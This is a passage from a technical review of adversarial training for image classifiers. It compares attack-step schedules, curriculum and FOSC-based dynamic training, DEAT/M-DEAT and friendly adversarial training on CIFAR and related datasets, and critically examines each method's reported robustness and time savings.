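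The advantage also varied by dataset. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the two-stage method reached 28.88%, against 26.60% for PGD-10, but one-step training with the safeguard reached 28.61%, so the final PGD stage added only 0.27 percentage points. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, the two-stage method and PGD-10 were nearly equal, at 21.82% and 21.62%, but the two-stage method took 592 minutes instead of 2,100.

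The first stage can omit the attack. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, trained a WideResNet on unaltered CIFAR-10 images before switching to PGD-10. Training time fell from 14.7 to 7.8 hours, and accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 48.5% to 49.7%. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) describes a similar switch after 100 of 200 epochs, which cut training time from 18,000 to 11,500 seconds.

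Hou and colleagues kept all ten attack steps but made them less exact early in training. The threshold below which their method reuses a layer's old output fell from 10% to zero over 200 epochs. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50, then recovered as the attack became more exact. The long period of poor attacks therefore did no lasting damage in that run, but stopping at epoch 50 would have left a much weaker network.

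### Attacking only some of the images

A schedule saves computation in some epochs, whereas running the full attack on only part of each batch saves it in every epoch. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) attacked a quarter of the images with PGD-10 and trained on the rest unaltered. Of their two rules for choosing which images to attack, the better one favours images with a small margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A margin near zero means the image lies close to the decision boundary. The other rule favours images whose gradient with respect to the weights points in the same direction as the batch average.

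On CIFAR-10, selecting images by margin gave 40.25% accuracy under PGD-40, compared with 38.02% for attacking every image and 30.23% for attacking a random quarter. Selecting by gradient gave only 32.19%. The paper lists AutoAttack among its tests but gives no scores for it and reports no repeated runs. The test attack may also be unreliable, because a network with no adversarial training kept 11.55% accuracy under it, and such networks normally fall to about zero at this budget.

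The method saved much less time than the number of passes would suggest. Attacking a quarter of the images should take about 3.75 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch: 2.5 for the attack, 1 for training on the clean images and 0.25 for training on the attacked ones. That is 34% of the passes in full PGD-10 training. But the measured training time was 198.53 minutes, which is 78% of the 255.62 minutes for full PGD-10 training. The paper describes this as nearly a twofold reduction.

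A later test was even less favourable. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, ran the margin rule three times on CIFAR-10. When the rule selected 20% of each batch, training took 99.94 minutes, compared with 18.73 minutes for full PGD training. Accuracy under PGD-50 was 31.92%, about the same as with random selection (31.95%) and below full PGD training (36.09%). Computing a margin takes only one forward pass, so the extra time is probably due to the implementation, but that would not explain the lack of any gain in robustness.

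Asante's group uses a different rule to choose which images to attack. They compare the network's output scores for an image with those for a cropped, flipped or partly erased copy, and divide the change in the scores by the change in the pixels. They then attack only the 20–30% of images with the highest ratio. On CIFAR-10, attacking 20% of images gave 38.49% accuracy under PGD-50, and training took 16.13 minutes, 14% less than full PGD training. The paper reports a larger time saving on CIFAR-100, 56%, but full PGD training took twice as long there as on CIFAR-10, even though the datasets are the same size and the selective methods took about the same time on both.

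The full PGD baseline in this study was also weak. Its 36.09% is far below the 51.74% that Li and colleagues obtained with the same kind of network under a similar attack, so the selection rule may not beat a well-trained baseline. The evidence for the two-stage schedule is stronger, because the schedule improved on a good baseline and saved about three quarters of the time. The two approaches could be combined, with a schedule setting the number of steps for the images the rule selects.

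### What a fixed schedule assumes

Amata's formula depends on T, the length of the run, which must therefore be set in advance. The strongest attacks come in the final epochs, but robust overfitting often begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. In Amata's CIFAR-10 run, that cut came at epoch 75, when the attack had eight steps. Stopping at epoch 78, as Li's group did, would have ended training before the attack reached nine steps. Their early-stopped PGD-10 network also scored over four points higher than Amata's PGD-10 baseline, on a harder test. The set-ups differ in other ways, but the stopping point may affect robustness more than the choice between Amata and PGD-10, whose robustness differs only slightly.

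Gupta and colleagues also found that switching to PGD after the learning rate had dropped lowered both clean and robust accuracy, probably because small weight updates limit how much the network can adapt. Their saving fell from 46.9% to 28% when they roughly halved the number of epochs and made the switch correspondingly earlier.

To fix a schedule in advance, the researcher also needs to know how hard the data are. Ye's group used 2 to 10 steps on CIFAR-10, 10 to 20 on Caltech256 and 5 to 40 on MNIST, and the reported training times do not include any search for these ranges. Settings that suit one dataset can fail badly on another. Teymourian and colleagues tested one-step methods on PathMNIST, a set of medical tissue images, using the best settings from earlier work. Two methods that hold up well on standard benchmarks reached only 1.90% and 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own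 method, which adjusts its step size to the curvature of the loss, reached 35.54%. It used the largest allowed step for almost the whole run on CIFAR-10 but kept changing the step size on PathMNIST. A schedule with 70 epochs of one-step training could therefore work on CIFAR-10 and collapse on data like PathMNIST, unless the training loop detects the failure.

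## Schedules that respond to the model during training

A training loop can also measure the network as it learns and add attack steps when the measurement crosses a threshold. Curriculum adversarial training measures accuracy on validation images, dynamic training measures FOSC, and M-DEAT measures the size of the gradient.

### Curriculum adversarial training

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary PGD training. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at about 45% and then fell, while its accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They blamed the use of a strong attack from the first epoch, so they divided training into lessons of increasing difficulty.

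Lesson l uses an attack of l steps, so lesson 0 is ordinary training on unaltered images. The final lesson on CIFAR-10 uses a seven-step attack. After each epoch, the training loop attacks the validation images with every step count from 0 to l and counts an image as correct only if all of these attacks fail. When the resulting accuracy has not improved for ten epochs, the loop restores the weights from the best epoch and starts the next lesson.

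Each attack starts from the unaltered image and takes l steps of size ε/l, so the steps add up to ε, the perturbation budget. The one-step attack is FGSM. In the seven-step attack, a pixel value changes by the full ε only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step, and a single reversal limits the change to 5/7 of ε. Amata's steps add up to 2.5 times the budget, which leaves more room to recover from a step in the wrong direction.

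The lessons alone did not make networks more robust, partly because of forgetting. Cai's group saw this most clearly on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with a budget of 12/255 and up to ten steps. After lesson 7, a ResNet-50 classified nearly 100% of images correctly under the six-step and seven-step attacks. After lesson 9, its accuracy under the six-step attack was below 10%. Each lesson trains only on its own attack, so the loss does not penalise the network for forgetting earlier ones. The six-step and nine-step attacks share the same budget, so a network that resisted all changes within that budget would resist both. The ResNet-50 had probably fitted the particular patterns that each attack produces.

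Cai and colleagues used batch mixing to counter the forgetting. In lesson l, they divided each batch equally among attacks of 0 to l steps. In lesson 7, a batch of 200 images contains 25 unaltered images, 25 with one attack step, 25 with two, and so on up to seven. Mixing also reduces the computation needed for the attack, because the average image in that lesson gets 3.5 steps instead of seven.

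The table gives results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The full test combined PGD attacks of up to 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and attacks transferred from other networks. An image counted as correct only if every attack failed. The last column adds quantisation, which rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels before it enters the network.

| Training method | Attacks of 0 to 7 steps | Full test | Full test with quantisation |
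|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 45.78% | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Lessons only | 67.48% | 41.09% | 62.78% |
| Batch mixing only | not reported | 38.69% | 39.90% |
| Lessons and batch mixing | 73.36% | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Batch mixing reduced forgetting. On SVHN, it raised the ResNet-50's accuracy under attacks of up to ten steps from 10.72% to 79.02%. But combining lessons with mixing left the CIFAR-10 network almost defenceless against attacks outside the curriculum. The paper's explanation is that training on attacks up to a given strength may not protect against stronger ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because PGD-7 training had the same maximum of seven steps and lost almost no accuracy on the full test. Mixing without lessons did not cause a collapse either. The network trained on weak attacks for a long time at the start, and its later batches still consisted mostly of weaker attacks,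 so it may have learned to defeat those attacks without becoming robust.

The method's best results therefore depend on quantisation. The 16 levels are so far apart that a change of 8/255 can move a value by at most one level. Cai's group argued that weak and strong attacks then often produce the same rounded image, so a network trained on weak attacks also resists strong ones. A less favourable explanation is that the attacks used for testing may have failed because they lacked a useful gradient. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack on the complete model needs a substitute, and the paper does not describe one. Cai's group knew that other researchers had already broken quantisation when it was the only defence.

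With quantisation, the complete method reached 69.27% on CIFAR-10 using a DenseNet-161, a larger convolutional network. That 2018 score is probably too high, because the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard reviewed in 2026 has only 75.28% under AutoAttack. The gains on SVHN look larger, at 75.66% against 19.59% for PGD training of a ResNet-50, but that baseline had barely learned, and its training accuracy failed to improve for long periods. Mixing and quantisation without lessons reached 72.67% on the same network, so the lessons added only three points.

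Cai and colleagues say the lessons greatly reduce training time but don't report any times. Waiting for accuracy to stall uses extra computation because the loop discards the weights from the last ten epochs of every lesson, or 80 epochs over eight lessons. With batch mixing, those 80 epochs need about as many forward and backward passes as 28 epochs of PGD-7 training, not counting the attacks on the validation images.

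### Dynamic training with FOSC

Wang and colleagues objected to using the number of steps as a measure of difficulty. When they reproduced curriculum training, attacks with the same number of steps produced examples with a wide range of FOSC values, so every batch mixed well-converged and poorly converged ones. Their alternative, dynamic training, sets a limit on FOSC and lets the number of steps vary between images.

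The limit at epoch t is

$$c_t = \max\Big(c_{\max} - \frac{t}{T'}\,c_{\max},\; 0\Big)$$

Here c_max is the limit at the start of training, and T′ is the epoch at which the limit reaches zero. The attack is PGD-10 with a random start and steps of ε/4. After each step, the training loop computes FOSC for every image and stops altering images whose FOSC has fallen below c_t. The rest continue for up to ten steps.

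On CIFAR-10, the group used c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100 in a run of 120 epochs. The last column below is for a hypothetical image whose FOSC is 0.4 after one attack step, 0.2 after two and 0.07 after three, and then stays slightly above zero. In a real run, these values would also change as the network learned.

| Epoch | Limit c_t | Steps for the example image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 2 |
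| 80 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

From epoch 100 onwards, an attack stops early only if FOSC is exactly zero, so the last 20 epochs are close to ordinary PGD-10 training. The paper's text describes the method correctly, but the inequality in its printed algorithm is reversed. Implemented as printed, the algorithm would freeze the poorly converged images and keep altering the converged ones.

The group compared dynamic training with PGD training and curriculum training on two networks. CW here is a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that uses 30 PGD steps and the same 8/255 budget as the other attacks.

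| Network and training method | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers, PGD-10 | 66.31% | 48.65% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight layers, curriculum | 72.40% | 50.47% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight layers, dynamic | 72.17% | 52.81% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet, Mądry's PGD training | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| WideResNet, curriculum | 77.43% | 57.17% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
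| WideResNet, dynamic | 85.03% | 63.53% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

Dynamic training was the most robust method against every attack tested, but its advantage over PGD training shrank as the attacks got harder. On the WideResNet, the gain was 7.4 points under FGSM, 2.9 under PGD-20 and 0.5 under CW. On the eight-layer network, the gains were 4.2, 2.4 and 0.9 points. AutoAttack, which came out after the paper, is harder than any of these attacks, so the true gain could be close to zero. The WideResNet's clean accuracy was also 2.3 points lower than Mądry's. The baseline figures are identical to those Mądry's group had published, which suggests that Wang and colleagues copied them instead of retraining the baseline. If so, differences in implementation could account for part of the gap.

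Curriculum training did worse here than in the paper that introduced it. On the WideResNet, it was 4.5 points less robust than PGD training under the CW attack and lost nearly ten points of clean accuracy.

Attacks transferred from another network are a weaker test. With PGD-20 examples from a ResNet-50, the eight-layer network's accuracy was 65.60% after PGD training, 71.13% after curriculum training and 72.02% after dynamic training. Each figure is within about 1.3 points of its clean accuracy after the same training, so the attack did almost no damage and the ranking is mostly the same as on clean images. On MNIST, the three methods were within 1.3 points of one another under transferred PGD-20 examples, and within 0.7 points when PGD-20 attacked each network directly.

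The earlier FOSC measurements left open whether well-converged training examples make a network robust or a robust network makes attacks converge, and this experiment helps answer that question. At epoch 100, more than 40% of the FOSC distribution under dynamic training lay near zero, compared with less than 30% under PGD training. The limit had reached zero by then, so both methods used the same ten-step attack. The lower FOSC must have come from the network, so at least part of the link between robustness and convergence reflects the network's effect on the attack. The result also suggests that the earlier epochs had a lasting effect, but it does not show which feature of their weaker attacks was responsible.

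Dynamic training is unlikely to save time, and its paper reports no training times. In the published algorithm, the loop computes gradients for the whole batch until every image has met the limit, so one difficult image can add steps for all the others. Checking FOSC after the last step also needs an extra gradient. This may be why the method took 13% longer than PGD-10 training in Ye's comparison. Removing finished images from the batch would save some computation in the early epochs, but the final 20 epochs would still need nearly all ten steps.

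A related algorithm, described in the machine-learning framework MindSpore, uses the loss instead of FOSC to set how many gradient passes each training image gets in each phase of training. The loss takes less computation than FOSC, but it levels off at different values for different images, so a single loss limit would stop some attacks too early and others too late.

### DEAT and batch replay

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training (DEAT) mainly for speed. It builds on free adversarial training, which trains on each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the images. They call each repetition a batch replay.

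With r replays, the weights receive r updates per batch. The first update uses the starting images, the second uses images after one attack step, and the last uses images after r − 1 steps. Eight replays need as many passes per batch as PGD-7 training. Standard free training keeps r fixed, while DEAT starts at r = 1, which amounts to ordinary training, and increases r during the run.

The paper tries two manual rules for the increase. DEAT-3 adds a replay every three epochs. A 12-epoch run therefore has three epochs each with one, two, three and four replays, or 30 passes over each batch. Free training with four replays needs 40 passes in ten epochs. DEAT-3 took 5.8 minutes and free training took 7.8, almost exactly the same ratio as their pass counts. DEAT-40% adds a replay whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy is lower, the researchers had to reduce this threshold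 to 20% by hand.

M-DEAT replaces the manual threshold with l_X, the gradient sum from the section on attack strength. It works as follows:

1. After the first epoch, increase r from 1 to 2.
2. After the second epoch, set the threshold to γ times that epoch's l_X, where γ is 1 or slightly more.
3. After every later epoch, compare l_X with the threshold. If l_X is larger, add a replay and set the threshold to γ times the new l_X.

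For example, if γ is 1.01 and l_X is 100 in the second epoch, the threshold is 101. An l_X of 100.5 in the third epoch changes nothing, but 103 in the fourth adds a replay and raises the threshold to about 104. The threshold never falls, so each additional replay requires l_X to exceed its previous peak.

The rule has the same weaknesses as l_X. If the loss merely becomes steeper, M-DEAT adds replays that bring little benefit, and if the gradients are nearly zero, it never strengthens the attack, even when the attack has stopped working.

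### What M-DEAT saved

The first set of tests used short runs of 10 to 12 epochs, with lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rose and then fell. The paper reports accuracy under PGD-100 and training time, averaged over three random seeds for the free, PGD and DEAT runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 43.86%, 5.6 min | 45.45%, 41.3 min | 24.17%, 41.6 min |
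| DEAT-3 | 42.94%, 5.8 min | 44.39%, 41.6 min | 23.89%, 41.7 min |
| DEAT-40% (20% on CIFAR-100) | 42.81%, 5.6 min | 45.03%, 38.9 min | 22.29%, 33.4 min |
| M-DEAT | 43.38%, 6.0 min | 45.27%, 43.1 min | 24.33%, 52.9 min |
| Free, 4 replays | 43.97%, 7.8 min | 46.17%, 55.4 min | 24.31%, 55.8 min |
| Free, 8 replays | 44.11%, 15.7 min | 46.99%, 110.8 min | 24.83%, 110.6 min |
| PGD-7 | 43.17%, 15.1 min | 44.80%, 109.1 min | 22.38%, 109.2 min |

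M-DEAT took less than half as long as PGD-7 and was slightly more robust, but PGD-7 is a poor baseline in runs this short. It makes only one weight update per batch, so it was still undertrained after ten epochs. Its clean accuracy on the ResNet-18 was 70.90%, compared with 79.88% for M-DEAT. Wong's group had reached 50.69% robust accuracy with PGD-7 and similar speed-up techniques in a 69-minute run.

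Free training with four replays is a fairer baseline. M-DEAT was 22–23% faster than this baseline on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy was 0.6 to 0.9 points lower. On CIFAR-100, M-DEAT was equally robust but only 5% faster. One-step training was at least as fast as M-DEAT in all three settings, and its robust accuracy was within half a point of M-DEAT's, so increasing the number of replays during training brought no clear benefit in short runs.

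The results change with 50 epochs of training and a learning rate that drops twice. In these tests on a ResNet-18, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also used the gradient rule with ordinary attack steps. The attack starts with one step, and the rule adds another whenever l_X exceeds its threshold. They adjusted the step size so that even a short attack could reach the edge of the budget. They applied the rule to PGD, TRADES and MART, a loss that gives extra weight to images the network misclassifies.

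| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | CW-20 | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 81.99% | 45.77% | 45.74% | 40.3 |
| Free, 6 replays | 82.49% | 48.16% | 47.42% | 122.4 |
| M-DEAT | 84.57% | 47.81% | 47.58% | 100.5 |
| PGD-7 | 80.07% | 49.03% | 47.95% | 158.8 |
| PGD with gradient rule | 80.82% | 49.12% | 48.13% | 144.1 |
| TRADES | 79.39% | 51.48% | 48.89% | 456.2 |
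| TRADES with gradient rule | 80.26% | 51.19% | 48.57% | 336.1 |
| MART | 75.59% | 54.23% | 48.60% | 147.7 |
| MART with gradient rule | 83.64% | 48.98% | 45.88% | 52.1 |

M-DEAT was now about two points more robust than one-step training, but took two and a half times as long. Compared with PGD-7, it took 37% less time and was 4.5 points more accurate on clean images, but 1.2 points less accurate under PGD-100. The paper describes M-DEAT as more accurate on every test than free training with six replays, but it was 0.35 points less accurate under PGD-100.

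The gradient rule cut PGD's training time by only 9%, from 159 minutes to 144. One-step training needs two forward-backward passes per batch and took 40.3 minutes, so each pass added about 20 minutes to a 50-epoch run. At that rate, PGD with the gradient rule averaged about six attack steps, close to its maximum of seven. The rule must have reached the maximum early, leaving few epochs with a shorter attack. It did not reduce robustness.

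With MART, by contrast, the rule cut training time by 65%. The same calculation gives an average of fewer than two attack steps, so the attack was weak for most of the run. Accuracy under PGD-100 fell by more than five points, while clean accuracy rose by eight. The baseline's time is also puzzling, because MART with a stated ten steps finished sooner than PGD with seven. The TRADES result is more convincing, because the rule cut training time by 26% and accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points under both attacks. None of the methods has AutoAttack scores.

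The paper attributes M-DEAT's efficiency to keeping the quality of the training examples steady. l_X rose during training under fixed PGD-7 and free training, but stayed roughly level under M-DEAT. However, it also stayed level under one-step training, which uses a weak attack with a fixed number of steps. A steady l_X therefore does not establish that adding steps caused the good results.

The jump in l_X at the onset of catastrophic overfitting is more useful because it can serve as a warning. The group repeated one-step training with steps of 12/255 and stopped each run when the rate of change of l_X rose sharply. Over five seeds, accuracy under PGD-100 averaged 41.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Stopping based on PGD attacks on saved training images gave 40.47%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The gradient-based criterion stopped the runs about four epochs earlier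 and needed no additional attacks.

*Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a revised version, added experiments on ImageNet. The first version claimed time savings of up to 60% for existing methods, but only MART achieved this. The code page for the revised paper gives lower maximum efficiency gains of 40% on CIFAR-10 and 34% on ImageNet. One abstract of the revised paper credits the rule with "maintaining or even enhancing" robustness, while another describes the robustness as similar, which better fits the PGD and TRADES results in the first version.

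### Tuning, cost and benefit

| Method | What the researcher must choose | Extra computation for the signal | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum training | Maximum steps and how long to wait for improvement | In the seven-step lesson, 28 attack steps per validation image per epoch | Robustness |
| Dynamic training | Starting limit and the epoch at which it reaches zero | About one extra gradient computation per batch | Robustness |
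| M-DEAT | Step size and γ | Almost none | Speed |

All of these methods still need tuning. Dynamic training depends on the planned length of the run, because the limit on FOSC falls at a fixed rate however well the network is doing. Only the number of steps for each image responds to the network. The starting limit is hard to transfer between datasets, since FOSC grows with the budget and the gradient. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating it from the average FOSC of a batch of weak adversarial examples, but they used 0.5 for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the budget on MNIST was nearly ten times as large.

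M-DEAT comes closest to working without adjustment, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues still used γ = 1 for the ResNet-18 and 1.01 for the WideResNet in the short runs. They chose a step size of 10/255 because 14/255, though it gave slightly better robustness, needed much more computation. Curriculum training needs no planned run length, but each lesson ends with a long wait.

Two comparisons with fixed schedules suggest that responding to the network adds little on these datasets. In the short runs, M-DEAT was only 0.4 to 0.9 points more robust under PGD-100 than the fixed schedule DEAT-3, and it took 3 to 4% longer on CIFAR-10 and 27% longer on CIFAR-100. In Ye's experiments, Amata's linear schedule came within 0.13 points of dynamic training under PGD-20 while taking 55% as long. A responsive rule should be most useful on data for which nobody knows a good schedule, such as the medical images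 on which one-step methods failed with borrowed settings. But the three original papers tested their rules only on MNIST, SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets, where good settings for a fixed schedule are easy to find.

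## Whether strong attacks early in training do harm

There are two arguments for starting adversarial training with a weak attack. The first is that strong early attacks waste time, because a network trained without them ends up just as robust. The second is that they do harm, leaving the finished network less robust than a weaker start would. If strong early attacks do harm, every group should use a step schedule, but if they only waste time, a group with plenty of computing power can do without one.

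For convolutional networks on small images, there is good evidence that strong attacks early in training waste computation. The evidence that they do harm is weaker, and at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 most of it comes from tests without AutoAttack.

### Evidence of waste

Gupta and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and saved its weights throughout training. They then used the saved weights to generate adversarial test images and tested the final network on them. The final network classified images generated with weights from the first epochs almost as well as unaltered ones. Attacks generated with weights saved after the first learning-rate cut were much more effective. The group concluded that adversarial examples from early in training have little influence on the final model.

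This test alone can't support that conclusion. An attack tailored to one set of weights is usually weaker against another, and the finished network may resist the early examples because it learned to during early training. Leaving out the early attacks is a better test, and the group did this in its runs that began with clean images. The table gives the accuracy of those runs under PGD-10. The runs in the last two columns stopped soon after the first cut in the learning rate.

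| Network | PGD throughout | Clean images first | PGD throughout, stopped early | Clean images first, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 48.5% | 49.7% | 49.2% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 42.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 40.4% | 40.6% | 41.1% |

The clean start lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.7 points in any comparison. On CIFAR-100, the two methods had the same robust accuracy on both ResNets. These results support the claim that strong attacks early in training are wasteful.

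The evidence of harm is less consistent. On the ResNet-18, the clean start gained 3.4 points in full-length runs but only 0.5 when both runs stopped early. Early stopping alone raised the accuracy of PGD training by 3.6 points, so most of the clean start's apparent benefit probably came from reduced robust overfitting. On the ResNet-50, early stopping turned a tiny gain into a small loss. Only the WideResNet gained more from the clean start with early stopping, and its lead of 4.4 points is the study's best evidence of harm. Most of that lead remained under a 100-step attack, but the study did not use AutoAttack. Its stopping rule also used the loss on test images, so the test set influenced the choice of model.

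*Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* offers an explanation for why strong attacks early in training are wasted. The neural tangent kernel is a matrix that describes how a weight update on one image changes the network's output on another. In a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs, the kernel changed quickly for about ten epochs, stayed almost still until the learning rate fell at epoch 100, and then changed again. Different training methods produced nearly the same kernel in the early phase but different kernels after the learning rate fell. If the kernel captures what matters for robustness, early attacks should do little lasting good or harm.

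The same paper reports similar final accuracy even when PGD training began at epoch 140, which reduced training time to 49% of the original. This seems to conflict with Gupta's finding that switching after a drop in the learning rate lowers accuracy, but the size of the learning rate cuts may explain the difference. Gupta's WideResNet runs cut the rate twice within five epochs, to a hundredth of its starting value. In the kernel experiments, the rate was still a tenth of its starting value at epoch 140, so the network could adapt to the attack for ten more epochs before the next cut.

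### Replacing the first 20 epochs with FGSM

The idea that strong early attacks do harm rests largely on an experiment by Wang and colleagues. They had noticed that FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 of PGD training than at epochs 60 and 100, so the attack seemed to converge more easily early in training. They took this as a sign that the network was overfitting to strong adversarial examples at that stage. To test this, they used FGSM instead of PGD-10 for the first 20 of 120 training epochs.

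The finished network was more robust to PGD, by a margin that the group called significant but showed only in a chart. PGD also converged better late in training, with the share of FOSC values between 0 and 0.1 rising from less than 30% to more than 35%. The change also cut computation by about 14%, counted in forward and backward passes.

The experiment is useful, but the reasoning behind it is doubtful. A low FOSC can reflect small gradients, which are likely at epoch 10 because gradients tend to grow during PGD training. Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ would remove the effect of gradient size.

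Even a truly well-converged attack would not indicate overfitting, which is a gap between performance on training images and on test images. FOSC on training images does not measure that gap. The group also saw low FOSC at epoch 10 in two runs, one with steps of ε/4 and one with steps of ε/8. These produced the most and least robust networks in their comparison of step sizes, so a low early FOSC does not predict a poor result.

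The improvement in the final network has several possible causes. The modified run had fewer epochs of PGD, so it had less time to overfit to PGD examples at any stage. FGSM also takes one step of ε, while the PGD attack took steps of ε/4. The group did not move the 20 weak epochs to the middle of the run, which would have tested whether their timing mattered. The paper's wording is cautious in places, and it concludes that very hard examples introduced too early "possibly" inhibit feature learning.

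### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed a mechanism by which strong attacks could harm training. PGD-10 takes all ten steps even if the network misclassifies the image after two. The other eight push the image further into the region of a wrong class. When this happens to many images, attacked birds and deer become mixed together, at least in the network's internal features, and the network then has to separate them.

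Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), looks for an adversarial example that only just fools the network. Among all allowed changes, it chooses

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_{y'} L(\theta, x', y') \ge \rho$$

The second term in the constraint is the loss for the label y′ to which the network gives the highest probability. The constraint therefore requires the loss for a wrong label to be at least ρ lower than the loss for the correct one. Among the images that meet this condition, FAT picks the one with the lowest loss on the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial training maximises that loss. If no allowed change makes the network misclassify the image, FAT maximises the loss too.

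In practice, FAT approximates this by stopping PGD early:

1. Before each step, check the network's prediction.
2. If the prediction is correct, take another step.
3. If it is wrong, take another step only if fewer than τ extra steps have followed a wrong prediction so far. Otherwise, stop.
4. Stop in any case after K steps.

Suppose K is 10, and the network first misclassifies an image after three steps and keeps misclassifying it. The attack then takes three steps with τ = 0, five with τ = 2, and ten with τ = 10, which is ordinary PGD-10.

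FAT produces a step schedule without a threshold on FOSC or validation accuracy. An untrained network misclassifies about nine in ten CIFAR-10 images before any attack, so with τ = 0 most images get no attack steps at first. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to cause an error. Zhang et al. found that the average step count rose during training, with a small jump each time the learning rate fell.

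#### Does the attack mix the classes?

To demonstrate the mixing, Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on unaltered pictures of birds and deer and plotted the output of one of its last layers in two dimensions. The two classes formed separate groups on clean images, overlapped heavily after PGD-20, and overlapped much less when the attack stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image.

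The plots confirm that longer attacks push images further across the boundary, but they don't show that training on these images is harmful. The network had started with ordinary training, which gives almost no robustness, so a 20-step attack could move its features a long way. Adversarial training is supposed to change the features so that an attack can no longer move them so far. Training results are needed to show whether the mixing prevents the network from learning.

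The group's own test of τ suggests that strong attacks early in training do not harm robustness, at least at a budget of 8/255. They trained a small network and a ResNet-18 with every value of τ from 0 to 10, five times each. Robust accuracy rose until about τ = 2 and then levelled off, whereas it should have fallen again towards τ = 10 if long attacks damaged robustness. Clean accuracy kept falling as τ rose.

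#### Clean or robust accuracy?

The table compares FAT with three standard methods on WideResNets. CW is the 30-step attack also used in the tests of dynamic training. All tests used a budget of about 8/255, but other settings differed slightly between the three methods, so comparisons are fair only within each method.

| Training method and training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
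| Mądry's PGD training, 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| FAT, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| FAT, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| FAT with TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| FAT with TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |
| MART, 8/255 | 83.62% | 58.24% | 53.67% |
| FAT with MART, 8/255 | 86.40% | 57.89% | 52.28% |
| FAT with MART, 16/255 | 84.39% | 59.13% | 52.85% |

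At the same training budget, FAT raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 2.8 points. Its effect on robust accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.4 points.

Doubling the training budget gave FAT higher PGD-20 accuracy than all three baselines, but under CW it beat only Mądry's PGD training, whose figures the group took from earlier work. These comparisons change the budget as well as the stopping rule, so they do not isolate the effect of stopping early.

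The best evidence that an attack can be too strong comes from training with large perturbation budgets. When Zhang's group trained a ResNet-18 with ordinary PGD-10, its robust accuracy dropped sharply at budgets above about 15/255, while FAT networks with τ = 0 or 1 remained robust to PGD. With τ = 3, robust accuracy began to fall above about 23/255. Consistent with this, Wang's group found that the benefit of starting with weak attacks shrank as the training budget fell to 2/255. Strong attacks may therefore do harm when the budget is large. But FAT kept τ fixed throughout these runs, so the runs do not show that the harm came from the early epochs.

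### Tests on well-tuned networks

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared early-stopped attacks and gradual starts with a carefully tuned baseline in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, evaluating robustness with AutoAttack. They trained with PGD-10 for 110 epochs, cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 105, and kept the weights with the best accuracy under PGD-10.

The early-stopped attacks followed FAT's rule, with τ increased by one at two points in the run, such as epochs 40 and 70. The gradual start used ε warm-up, which raises the perturbation budget from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs.

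| Change to PGD-10 training | ResNet-18: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | WideResNet: clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| Early-stopped, τ rises at 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% | 88.29% | 56.06% | 50.19% |
| Early-stopped, τ rises at 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% | 88.25% | 55.49% | 49.44% |
| Early-stopped, τ rises at 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% | 88.81% | 56.41% | 49.81% |
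| ε warm-up, 10 epochs | 82.64% | 53.65% | 48.44% | 86.66% | 56.25% | 51.88% |
| ε warm-up, 15 epochs | 82.75% | 53.27% | 48.17% | 86.43% | 56.37% | 52.06% |
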